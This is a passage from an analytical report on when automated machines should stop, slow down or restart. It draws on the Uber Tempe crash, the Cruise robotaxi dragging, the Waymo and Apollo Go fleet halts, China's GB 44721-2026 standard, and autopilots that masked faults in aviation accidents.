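Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of a safety standard that caused a worker's death, and a court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In a separate case, a judge upheld most of OSHA's citations, which brought penalties of more than $1.3 million.

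### The risk of clearing a stop

Both accidents show how a stop can lead to harm even when nobody bypasses a safeguard. If a person has to clear the stop, they must go where the machine can hit them, so a false stop can create a hazard where there was none.

The cost rule can include this risk. If e is the chance that clearing a stop leads to a serious injury, and H is the harm of a collision, each stop costs an extra eH. Suppose e is 1 in 100,000, an invented figure, and H is 1,000,000 as before. The cost of a stop then rises from 20 to 30, and the threshold for stopping instead of slowing down rises from 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 3,400.

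Suppose a robot can only stop or continue, and a reading indicates a 1 in 200,000 chance that someone is in its path. Stopping would injure more people than continuing, because the risk to whoever clears the stop is twice as high. This is true only if a person has to clear every such stop.

A small risk per stop adds up across a fleet. In the earlier example, 200 robots produced 10 false stops an hour, or 20,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. If clearing each one carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury, the site could expect one about every five years from false stops alone.

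People may also become less careful the more often they clear stops, much as German operators seemed to grow used to bypassed machines. Frequent false stops would then bring people into the machine's path more often and make each entry more dangerous.

A robot that waits for dust to settle and then drives on by itself does not add this risk, because nobody approaches it. Sites should therefore separately count the stops that need a person. They can also let people clear faults from outside the danger area. At Ajin, workers could reach some sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain protected them, but not the one the operator was trying to clear. Moving that sensor, or making it cleanable from outside, would have removed the reason to go in.

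### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

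The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
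| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road. When it did predict movement for a vehicle or bicycle, the predicted path followed the lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

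The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators that it had added the delay because of concerns that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began.

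When the one second had passed, the car still could not avoid the woman without exceeding its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision unless the braking limits were also changed. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. At its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s², it needed nearly 27 m to stop, even if it reached that deceleration immediately. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

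Braking earlier and more gently would have worked better. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m away, and moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 m. The software's classification of the object was uncertain, which could itself have been a reason to slow down. Instead, each new classification produced a new prediction that left the car's speed almost unchanged.

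Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the death. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, for reasons unrelated to false alarms. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car began to brake 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the success rate may be too high. The simulation still suggests that a system allowed to brake hard immediately could have prevented the collision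 or made it much less severe.

Uber's engineers had reason to worry about false alarms. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, though the figures do not show whether it caused any of these.

Uber made the mistake of weakening the car's automatic response without making sure that the operator could replace it. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little, and failed to prevent them from relying too heavily on the automation.

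The NTSB found that the woman also contributed to the accident by crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. But a driving system for public roads has to cope with people who break traffic rules, just as a warehouse robot must cope with people who step into its aisle without looking.

The designers had made the car less cautious before the operator got in, so this was not a bypass by a frustrated user. The car operated as designed, and nobody had to tamper with it.

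Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it fits the finding that the car had enough time to stop.

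### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on for 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) relies on their joint report but notes that Cruise commissioned it and that the technical part is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The report's findings about Cruise's errors deserve more trust than any that excuse the company.

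Exponent found that the robotaxi correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car at first, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The robotaxi slowed slightly just before hitting her. She then fell out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the robotaxi to pull over.

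CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that led the car to keep moving. The car did not detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. A correct reading would have led to an emergency stop.

After a minor side impact, pulling over makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The safe state therefore depended on the type of collision. The car misidentified the collision and, while moving toward a safer place to stop, dragged the woman along the road.

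However its software classified the collision, the robotaxi would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed put afterward. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. The paper also notes that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs partly in view, though the software did not detect that the car was dragging her. A remote worker with access to that picture might have noticed her.

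Waiting also does harm, but comparatively little. Suppose that stopping in a traffic lane for ten minutes does 200 units of harm, including the risk to other road users, and that driving over a trapped person does 1,000,000. The car should then wait if the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1 in 5,000. When a car has just been tracking a pedestrian, hits something and can no longer detect her, the chance is surely much higher.

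It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, however, argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the impact but was not programmed to recognise that the other car was about to hit her. The case for waiting after the collision does not depend on which conclusion is right.

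The woman survived with severe injuries. Two cars had hit her before the dragging began, so it is hard to say how much worse the dragging made them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash.

### Stopping, continuing and restarting

In Tempe, the machine should have slowed down or stopped when it was uncertain. In the other three cases, the machine had already stopped, and somebody was hurt when it moved again. The restart was the most dangerous step in those cases, and a designer who considers only when a robot should stop would miss it.

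The forklift and the Cruise car both moved because their sensors no longer detected anything in the way, or detected the wrong thing. The forklift's sensors did not cover the area under its forks, and the Cruise car had lost track of the woman beneath it. An empty protective field shows that a path is clear only if the field covers every place where the machine could hurt someone.

The restart has to depend on evidence that a man kneeling under the raised forks has left. A longer wait before restarting would not solve the problem, because he may stay there for minutes. The manual reset in the industrial robot standard is one way to get that evidence.

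Requiring a reset after every halt would bring more people to the robots, which could increase the risk of clearing stops. A required reset makes most sense where somebody already has to approach the machine, as at the bottling plant, or where the machine may have hit a person. A robot that halts when someone crosses its aisle can safely restart by itself, provided that its sensors cover the whole danger area and the person has left it.

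If a robot detects a person next to it and then loses track of them, its software could also treat them as still present until it detects them elsewhere or somebody confirms that the area is clear. This rule would have applied to the Cruise accident, and Uber's decision to keep an object's tracking history follows similar reasoning. It would cause more false stops, because people often leave through places that a robot's sensors do not cover. A remote worker with a camera view could clear many of these stops.

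### Why accidents give no rates

Investigators studied these four accidents because someone died or was seriously injured. They do not write official reports when a forklift stops for a worker or when a worker clears plastic without harm. So although three of the four accidents involved a restart, this does not show that restarts cause three quarters of robot injuries.

Accident reports can mislead readers about the accident rate even when they include the number of trips. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles in total. One death in that distance isn't a fair estimate of the rate, since the route attracted attention only because the death happened there. A fair estimate would also have to include Uber's other routes and cities, and it would still be very uncertain with only one death.

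Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that official American injury records have no standard codes for robots and lack detail about how each injury happened. Washington State's investigators look for cases by searching the records for keywords, so they can miss a robot injury described in other words.

A warehouse can measure the risk of clearing stops before an accident happens. It can log how often people approach a stopped robot, and use video to check how many of them press the emergency stop first and whether the robot moves while they are still within reach. Those counts would provide the number of exposures, which accident reports lack, and show whether the problem is getting worse.

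## Robotaxi fleets that halted together

Accidents involving single machines don't show what happens when a fleet halts. Companies have little reason to publicise a fleet halt inside a warehouse, but two robotaxi fleets have halted on public streets. In San Francisco in December 2025, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to answer their requests. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic. Waymo's cars faced an ambiguous scene and Apollo Go's apparently suffered a system or communication failure, so neither halt was due to a plain sensor fault.

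### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

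The timing of requests matters as much as their number. Suppose the cars requested confirmation at one in ten of the 7,000 signals, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the 700 requests arrived evenly between noon and 11 pm, remote staff would receive about one a minute. If half of them arrived within a single hour, staff would receive nearly six a minute during that hour.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxis. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the police, the fire department and emergency dispatchers.

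| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | Cars start to detect dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
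| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars peak | SFMTA |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help, or nearly two per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport planning agency (SFCTA), gives at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. The agency also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably confusing stops with cars.

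Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include waits caused by congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so the figure is not a count of false stops. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. A car that drove on after five minutes may have been waiting needlessly for an answer or stuck behind a lorry.

### Two queues for help

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Another Waymo car stopped in the way of an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. The city says its records are incomplete because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

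Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo when they tried to report where the cars were. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At a hearing before the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the cars and the hotline.

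Suspending the service didn't clear the streets, and reports peaked afterwards. One likely reason is that a car returning to a depot still has to cross dark junctions and may send another request at each one. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which would have reduced this effect.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and took almost another hour to suspend the service. But the software also contributed, even if it worked as intended, because it relied on somebody answering requests promptly and gave the cars no good alternative when nobody did.

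The CPUC said it was looking into the stalled cars, according to Republic World (2025), and a judge at the commission later asked the companies and the city about them. The commission does not appear to have published findings, so the public figures come from Waymo, which wants to limit new rules, and the city, which is seeking more. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and how long cars stop.

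Waymo apologised at the March hearing and agreed that the city relies too heavily on first responders to remove disabled cars. It declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of cars to remote workers. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge its staff could handle.

### Letting the cars decide more

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. This gives the cars more context, which should reduce their requests and let them cross junctions "more decisively".

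The mark could reduce false stops without making the cars less careful. A signal may look dark because it has lost power or because the car has failed to detect a lit lamp. If the whole district has no electricity, a power failure is much more likely, so the car can classify the signal with more confidence. Under the cost rule, the estimated probability of a hazard falls while the threshold for stopping stays the same.

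But Waymo could also have raised the threshold for requests, so that its cars cross on weaker evidence. Either change would reduce requests, so a drop doesn't show which one the company made. A power cut explains why the signal is dark, but a car still has to judge whether the driver approaching from the left will stop. Counts of collisions and near misses at dark signals before and after the update would show whether the cars have become less safe.

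The mark is also new information that the whole fleet shares, so if Waymo marked the wrong district, every car there could misjudge signals in the same way.

The manufacturer changed its own safeguard and announced the change, so this was not bypass. But the mayor, the fire department and the public had complained about the stops, and the manufacturer responded by reducing how often its cars wait for a person. Warehouse technicians can face similar pressure from supervisors without having the data or authority to change the settings safely.

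### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more. Later press estimates range from 80 to 200. Nobody was injured, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

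One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described his journey to Wang for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

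Lu's account shows why stopping in place was a poor safe state here. A passenger who stays in the car risks being hit from behind, and one who gets out has to walk across fast traffic. The car's doors and hazard lights worked, but they didn't make it safe for him to leave.

### Lost connection or stop command?

The police attributed the halt to a suspected "system failure", a term that could cover almost any fault. Press reports give two explanations, which differ on whether the cars could still communicate with Baidu.

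According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also inferred that lost communication was a likelier cause than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once.

Carscoops (2026) instead cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. That order could have reached the cars only if the connection was working.

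Passengers' accounts fit a network problem somewhat better. Lu's car played an automated message about a "network issue" after about half an hour. Customer service gave another passenger the same explanation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese article on the later restart. But messages to customers are weak evidence of a technical cause. The second passenger reached customer service from inside the car within about fifteen seconds, so at least one connection was working, though it may have been separate from the one used for driving.

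On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau said that it had begun an investigation and would publish the results, which could settle what caused the halt. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause in any detail. By 5 September, Baidu had still not explained it, according to FintecDaily.

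Other operators need to know the cause because the remedies differ. If the connection failed, Baidu should let a car that has lost contact pull over using its own sensors. If an engineer sent a bad command, Baidu should test such commands on a few cars before sending them to a fleet, and the cars should move out of fast lanes before obeying a routine order to stop. In either case, passengers would have been in much less danger if the cars had been able to pull over by themselves.

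### The permit freeze and the restart

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new driverless vehicle permits nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities, but existing services outside Wuhan could continue. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that four government bodies met eight companies and demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection" from each.

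The authorities finished an industry-wide review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, unnamed sources told Bloomberg. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily describes the restart as limited to outlying areas with less traffic. A user in one district completed a trip, while users in another waited a long time without finding a car.

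On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that customers accept when they order a ride. This may affect who pays after another failure, but it does not help a passenger stuck on an elevated road.

These events differ from abandonment as researchers use the term, because officials and the company withdrew the cars before customers could show whether they would keep using them. But the consequences were larger than individual users could have caused. One evening's halt took the service off Wuhan's streets for about four months and delayed the expansion of companies whose cars had not stopped.

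### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 car must handle problems without relying on a driver, though only under the conditions it was designed for. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

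SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies, sets out the main requirements:

- The system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human.
- It must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it has to stop driving.
- Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life.
- Inspectors review the company's safety management and its safety file, and independent testers check the vehicle in simulation, on a test track and on the road.

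Earlier drafts show more clearly what a safe stop might involve. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that a Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond must be able to change lanes and park where it doesn't obstruct traffic. EVMagz adds that the draft allowed Level 4 cars to receive remote assistance and required them to give way to emergency vehicles.

The most relevant rule on lost communication is in the version that officials completed in June. If communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

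The 2024 voluntary standard that GB 44721-2026 replaces already required "reasonable control strategies" when a car was about to leave its permitted operating conditions, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). "Reasonable" is open to interpretation, and a manufacturer could argue that it includes stopping in the lane. The comparison with a competent human makes that argument harder to defend, because a competent driver who loses phone signal on an elevated road keeps driving to a safe place.

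Officials published a draft of the standard in February, before the Wuhan halt, so the standard as a whole was not a response to it. The halt may have influenced the rule on lost communication, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Rules for single cars also do little about the number of people available to help, which local rules address more directly. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI language models, lists Shanghai measures for driverless test and demonstration vehicles, effective from 30 October 2026. A company must send somebody to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes and have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three if the authorities approve. These details need checking against the original documents.

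With one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 100 would have at least 34 officers. If all the cars stopped at once and each needed four minutes of attention, as in the earlier warehouse example, the officers could deal with them in about 12 minutes. But remote officers can't help a car that has lost its connection. If the whole fleet lost its connection, the company would have to send people to 100 places within 15 minutes, and few companies are likely to keep that many crews on duty.

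### Does a stop in a traffic lane count as safe?

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a lower limit, so that not every stop qualifies. He has pressed for four years to add one to SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody helps. Smith accepts the Level 4 label for a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for remote assistance. If the car instead pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it depends on a person to get it out of danger, and Smith thinks Level 3 would arguably be the more accurate label.

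When Smith first made this argument, he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited. He considers the San Francisco traffic jams an example of the problem, and Waymo confirmed in its filing that some cars stood still at dark junctions until remote staff answered.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Smith. The closest thing to a defence comes from industry insiders quoted in FintecDaily, who said the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and described this as a deliberate strategy to keep people safe. The article also says Waymo's cars had followed a minimal risk strategy that local rules require. Even if both claims are true, they don't address Smith's question of whether such a stop should satisfy the requirement.

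Waymo could convincingly argue that a car waiting ten seconds at a dark junction has only paused, as careful human drivers do, but not that a car waiting ten minutes has. The CPUC's two-minute limit for counting a stop is one possible cutoff.

Another objection is that moving can be more dangerous than stopping, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, because a human driver would also stop in the lane if the steering had failed or if they might have just run somebody over.

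Whether the car should pull over also depends on how long it would otherwise stand in the lane. The earlier example assumed that ten minutes in a traffic lane did 200 units of harm and that driving over a trapped person did 1,000,000. If harm grows in proportion to time, a two-hour stop does 2,400 units, so pulling over does less harm unless the risk of injuring somebody that badly is greater than about 1 in 420. The risk should be far lower for a car that has only lost its connection and can still detect everything around it. A designer who assumes that help will arrive within ten minutes will therefore set the wrong rule for a night when it takes two hours.

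### What applies to warehouses

Tech Brew (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxi fleets especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. That explanation fits Wuhan better than San Francisco, where the cars' computers and connections apparently kept working. The San Francisco cars were affected by the same power cut and relied on the same limited number of remote staff. A warehouse with no cloud connection could suffer the same kind of backlog if a power cut changed the lighting in every aisle and all its robots asked for help.

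The power cut also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had to start recalling cars two hours before requests surged. A power cut in a warehouse could similarly disable the wireless network, the chargers and the attendants' screens together, so a recovery plan that relies on any of them may fail during the outage.

Machines can also block each other, as Smith noticed of some robotaxis in images from San Francisco. Smith suggested that staff may have to free particular cars first. Suppose five robots are standing in an aisle, 30 requests are waiting, and an attendant handles one a minute in order of arrival. If the robot at the front sent the last request, all five robots wait half an hour, even if the attendant has already cleared the four behind it. Moving its request to the top of the list frees the aisle in about a minute. Fleet software that tracks every robot's position can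 work out this order if it is still connected to them.

Standing still is much safer in a warehouse than on an elevated road. A warehouse robot carries no passengers, travels slowly and usually has nothing behind it travelling at 80 km/h. Staff can close an aisle, and most can walk around a stopped robot. A robot that loses its network connection may therefore stop at the last point the control system released, as VDA 5050 specifies, as long as that point isn't in front of a fire door or in the middle of a junction. The city's experience with the ambulance is a reason for engineers to keep those places clear when they plan routes.

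Sending a routine stop order to a few robots first would limit the damage from a mistaken command like the one Carscoops describes. But some sites halt the whole fleet before anybody walks onto the floor, and an emergency stop has to reach every robot immediately. The software should therefore delay only routine orders, even though one mistaken emergency stop could still halt the fleet.

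## Automation that compensates without telling people

Silent compensation prevents false stops, but it also removes a visible sign that something is wrong, such as a hundred cars standing in traffic. A fault can then go unnoticed for weeks.

### How a correction hides a fault

Take again the robot that pulls to the left because of a worn wheel. Its controller compares its position with the middle of the lane and steers right by whatever amount removes the difference. The error that people can see is

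visible error = pull − correction

Suppose also that the pull grows by 0.1° a day and the controller can correct up to 5°. For 50 days, the controller fully corrects the pull, so no error is visible.

By day 40, the controller is using 4° of its available 5° of correction, leaving only 1°. A sloping floor that requires another 1.5° would now push the robot out of its lane, although the same slope was harmless in the first week.

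The worst moment may come when a person takes over. If an attendant switches to a joystick on day 45, the 4.5° correction that was offsetting six weeks of wear disappears and the robot immediately veers left, possibly beside a rack or a colleague.

Even if no designer intends it, a controller that keeps a machine on course will hide a gradual fault unless somebody adds a way to report how much it is correcting.

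### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people lost thrust in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

Uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9°. The standard remedy also involves the rudder, which this autopilot could not use.

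| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the first 40 seconds of the table, the bank angle changed by about one degree, while the autopilot went from using 31% of its range to 87%. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll right, slowly at first and then faster.

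The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. At about 10:14:50, he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. He had not applied any rudder, and the aircraft was already banked far to the right. It rolled through a full turn and dived into cloud, where he lost his sense of which way was up. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries, and parts of the tail broke off.

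The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make each correction himself and would probably have noticed the corrections growing.

The crew knew the engine had failed, but not how little of the autopilot's range was left. The turned wheel was in front of the captain the whole time, but pilots did not normally include it in their instrument scan.

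### Too little feedback or too much automation?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989; journal version 1990) used this flight to argue that people blame automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automation may expand human operators' problems instead of eliminating them. Norman agreed with much of that analysis but concluded instead that the equipment was not yet capable enough to keep people informed.

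He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As an engine lost power, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain isn't flying in either case, but the autopilot makes the growing correction without reporting it.

Norman also describes an accident without automation, in which a person's silence evidently hid a problem as a machine's can. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer noticed that they were too low and said so, but the lack of an answer did not alarm him because this captain hardly ever answered. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

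In a third case, from a confidential pilot report, an autopilot was holding an airliner level while fuel leaked from one wing. The flight engineer mentioned that the wrong tank was emptying, although he didn't know why. His remark led the captain to look around and see that the control wheel had turned to the right. By then, the wings were about 2,000 pounds (900 kg) out of balance.

According to Norman, designers omit this kind of feedback partly because the equipment works without it. For example, an engineer whose task is to keep an aircraft level has completed it once the aircraft stays level, even without the feedback.

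Norman writes that the crew of the China Airlines flight had too little time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit. But the NTSB counted more than three minutes between the loss of thrust and the loss of control, and called this more than enough time to react. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews had restarted it and continued without trouble.

The two accounts are compatible. The crew had time, but the steady horizon gave them little reason to use it. Telling pilots to watch more carefully may not help much. While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was only one trial, but having read the report should have made him more likely to notice.

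Long periods of good performance make the problem worse. In a later essay about self-driving cars, Norman again argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors come to expect it to work.

### American Eagle 4184

A second accident is a less clear example of the pattern. On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) reports that the plane had circled for 39 minutes while waiting to approach Chicago.

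Large drops of water, still liquid below freezing, struck the wings and froze. Rubber boots on the front edge of each wing inflated to crack the ice off, but a ridge of ice built up behind the boots, out of their reach. The flight recorder shows small increases in drag 24 minutes and 6 minutes before the crew lost control. The crew knew there was ice and mentioned it twice, without apparent concern.

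The crew had extended the flaps, which kept the nose low. During a descent, a warning sounded because the aircraft was flying too fast for that setting, and they retracted the flaps. The autopilot then raised the nose to hold the selected rate of descent. At the steeper angle, the air flowing over the ice ridge separated from the wing and pulled the right aileron out of position. The autopilot could not control such a rapid movement and disconnected. Within a quarter of a second, the ailerons were fully deflected, and the aircraft rolled 77° to the right.

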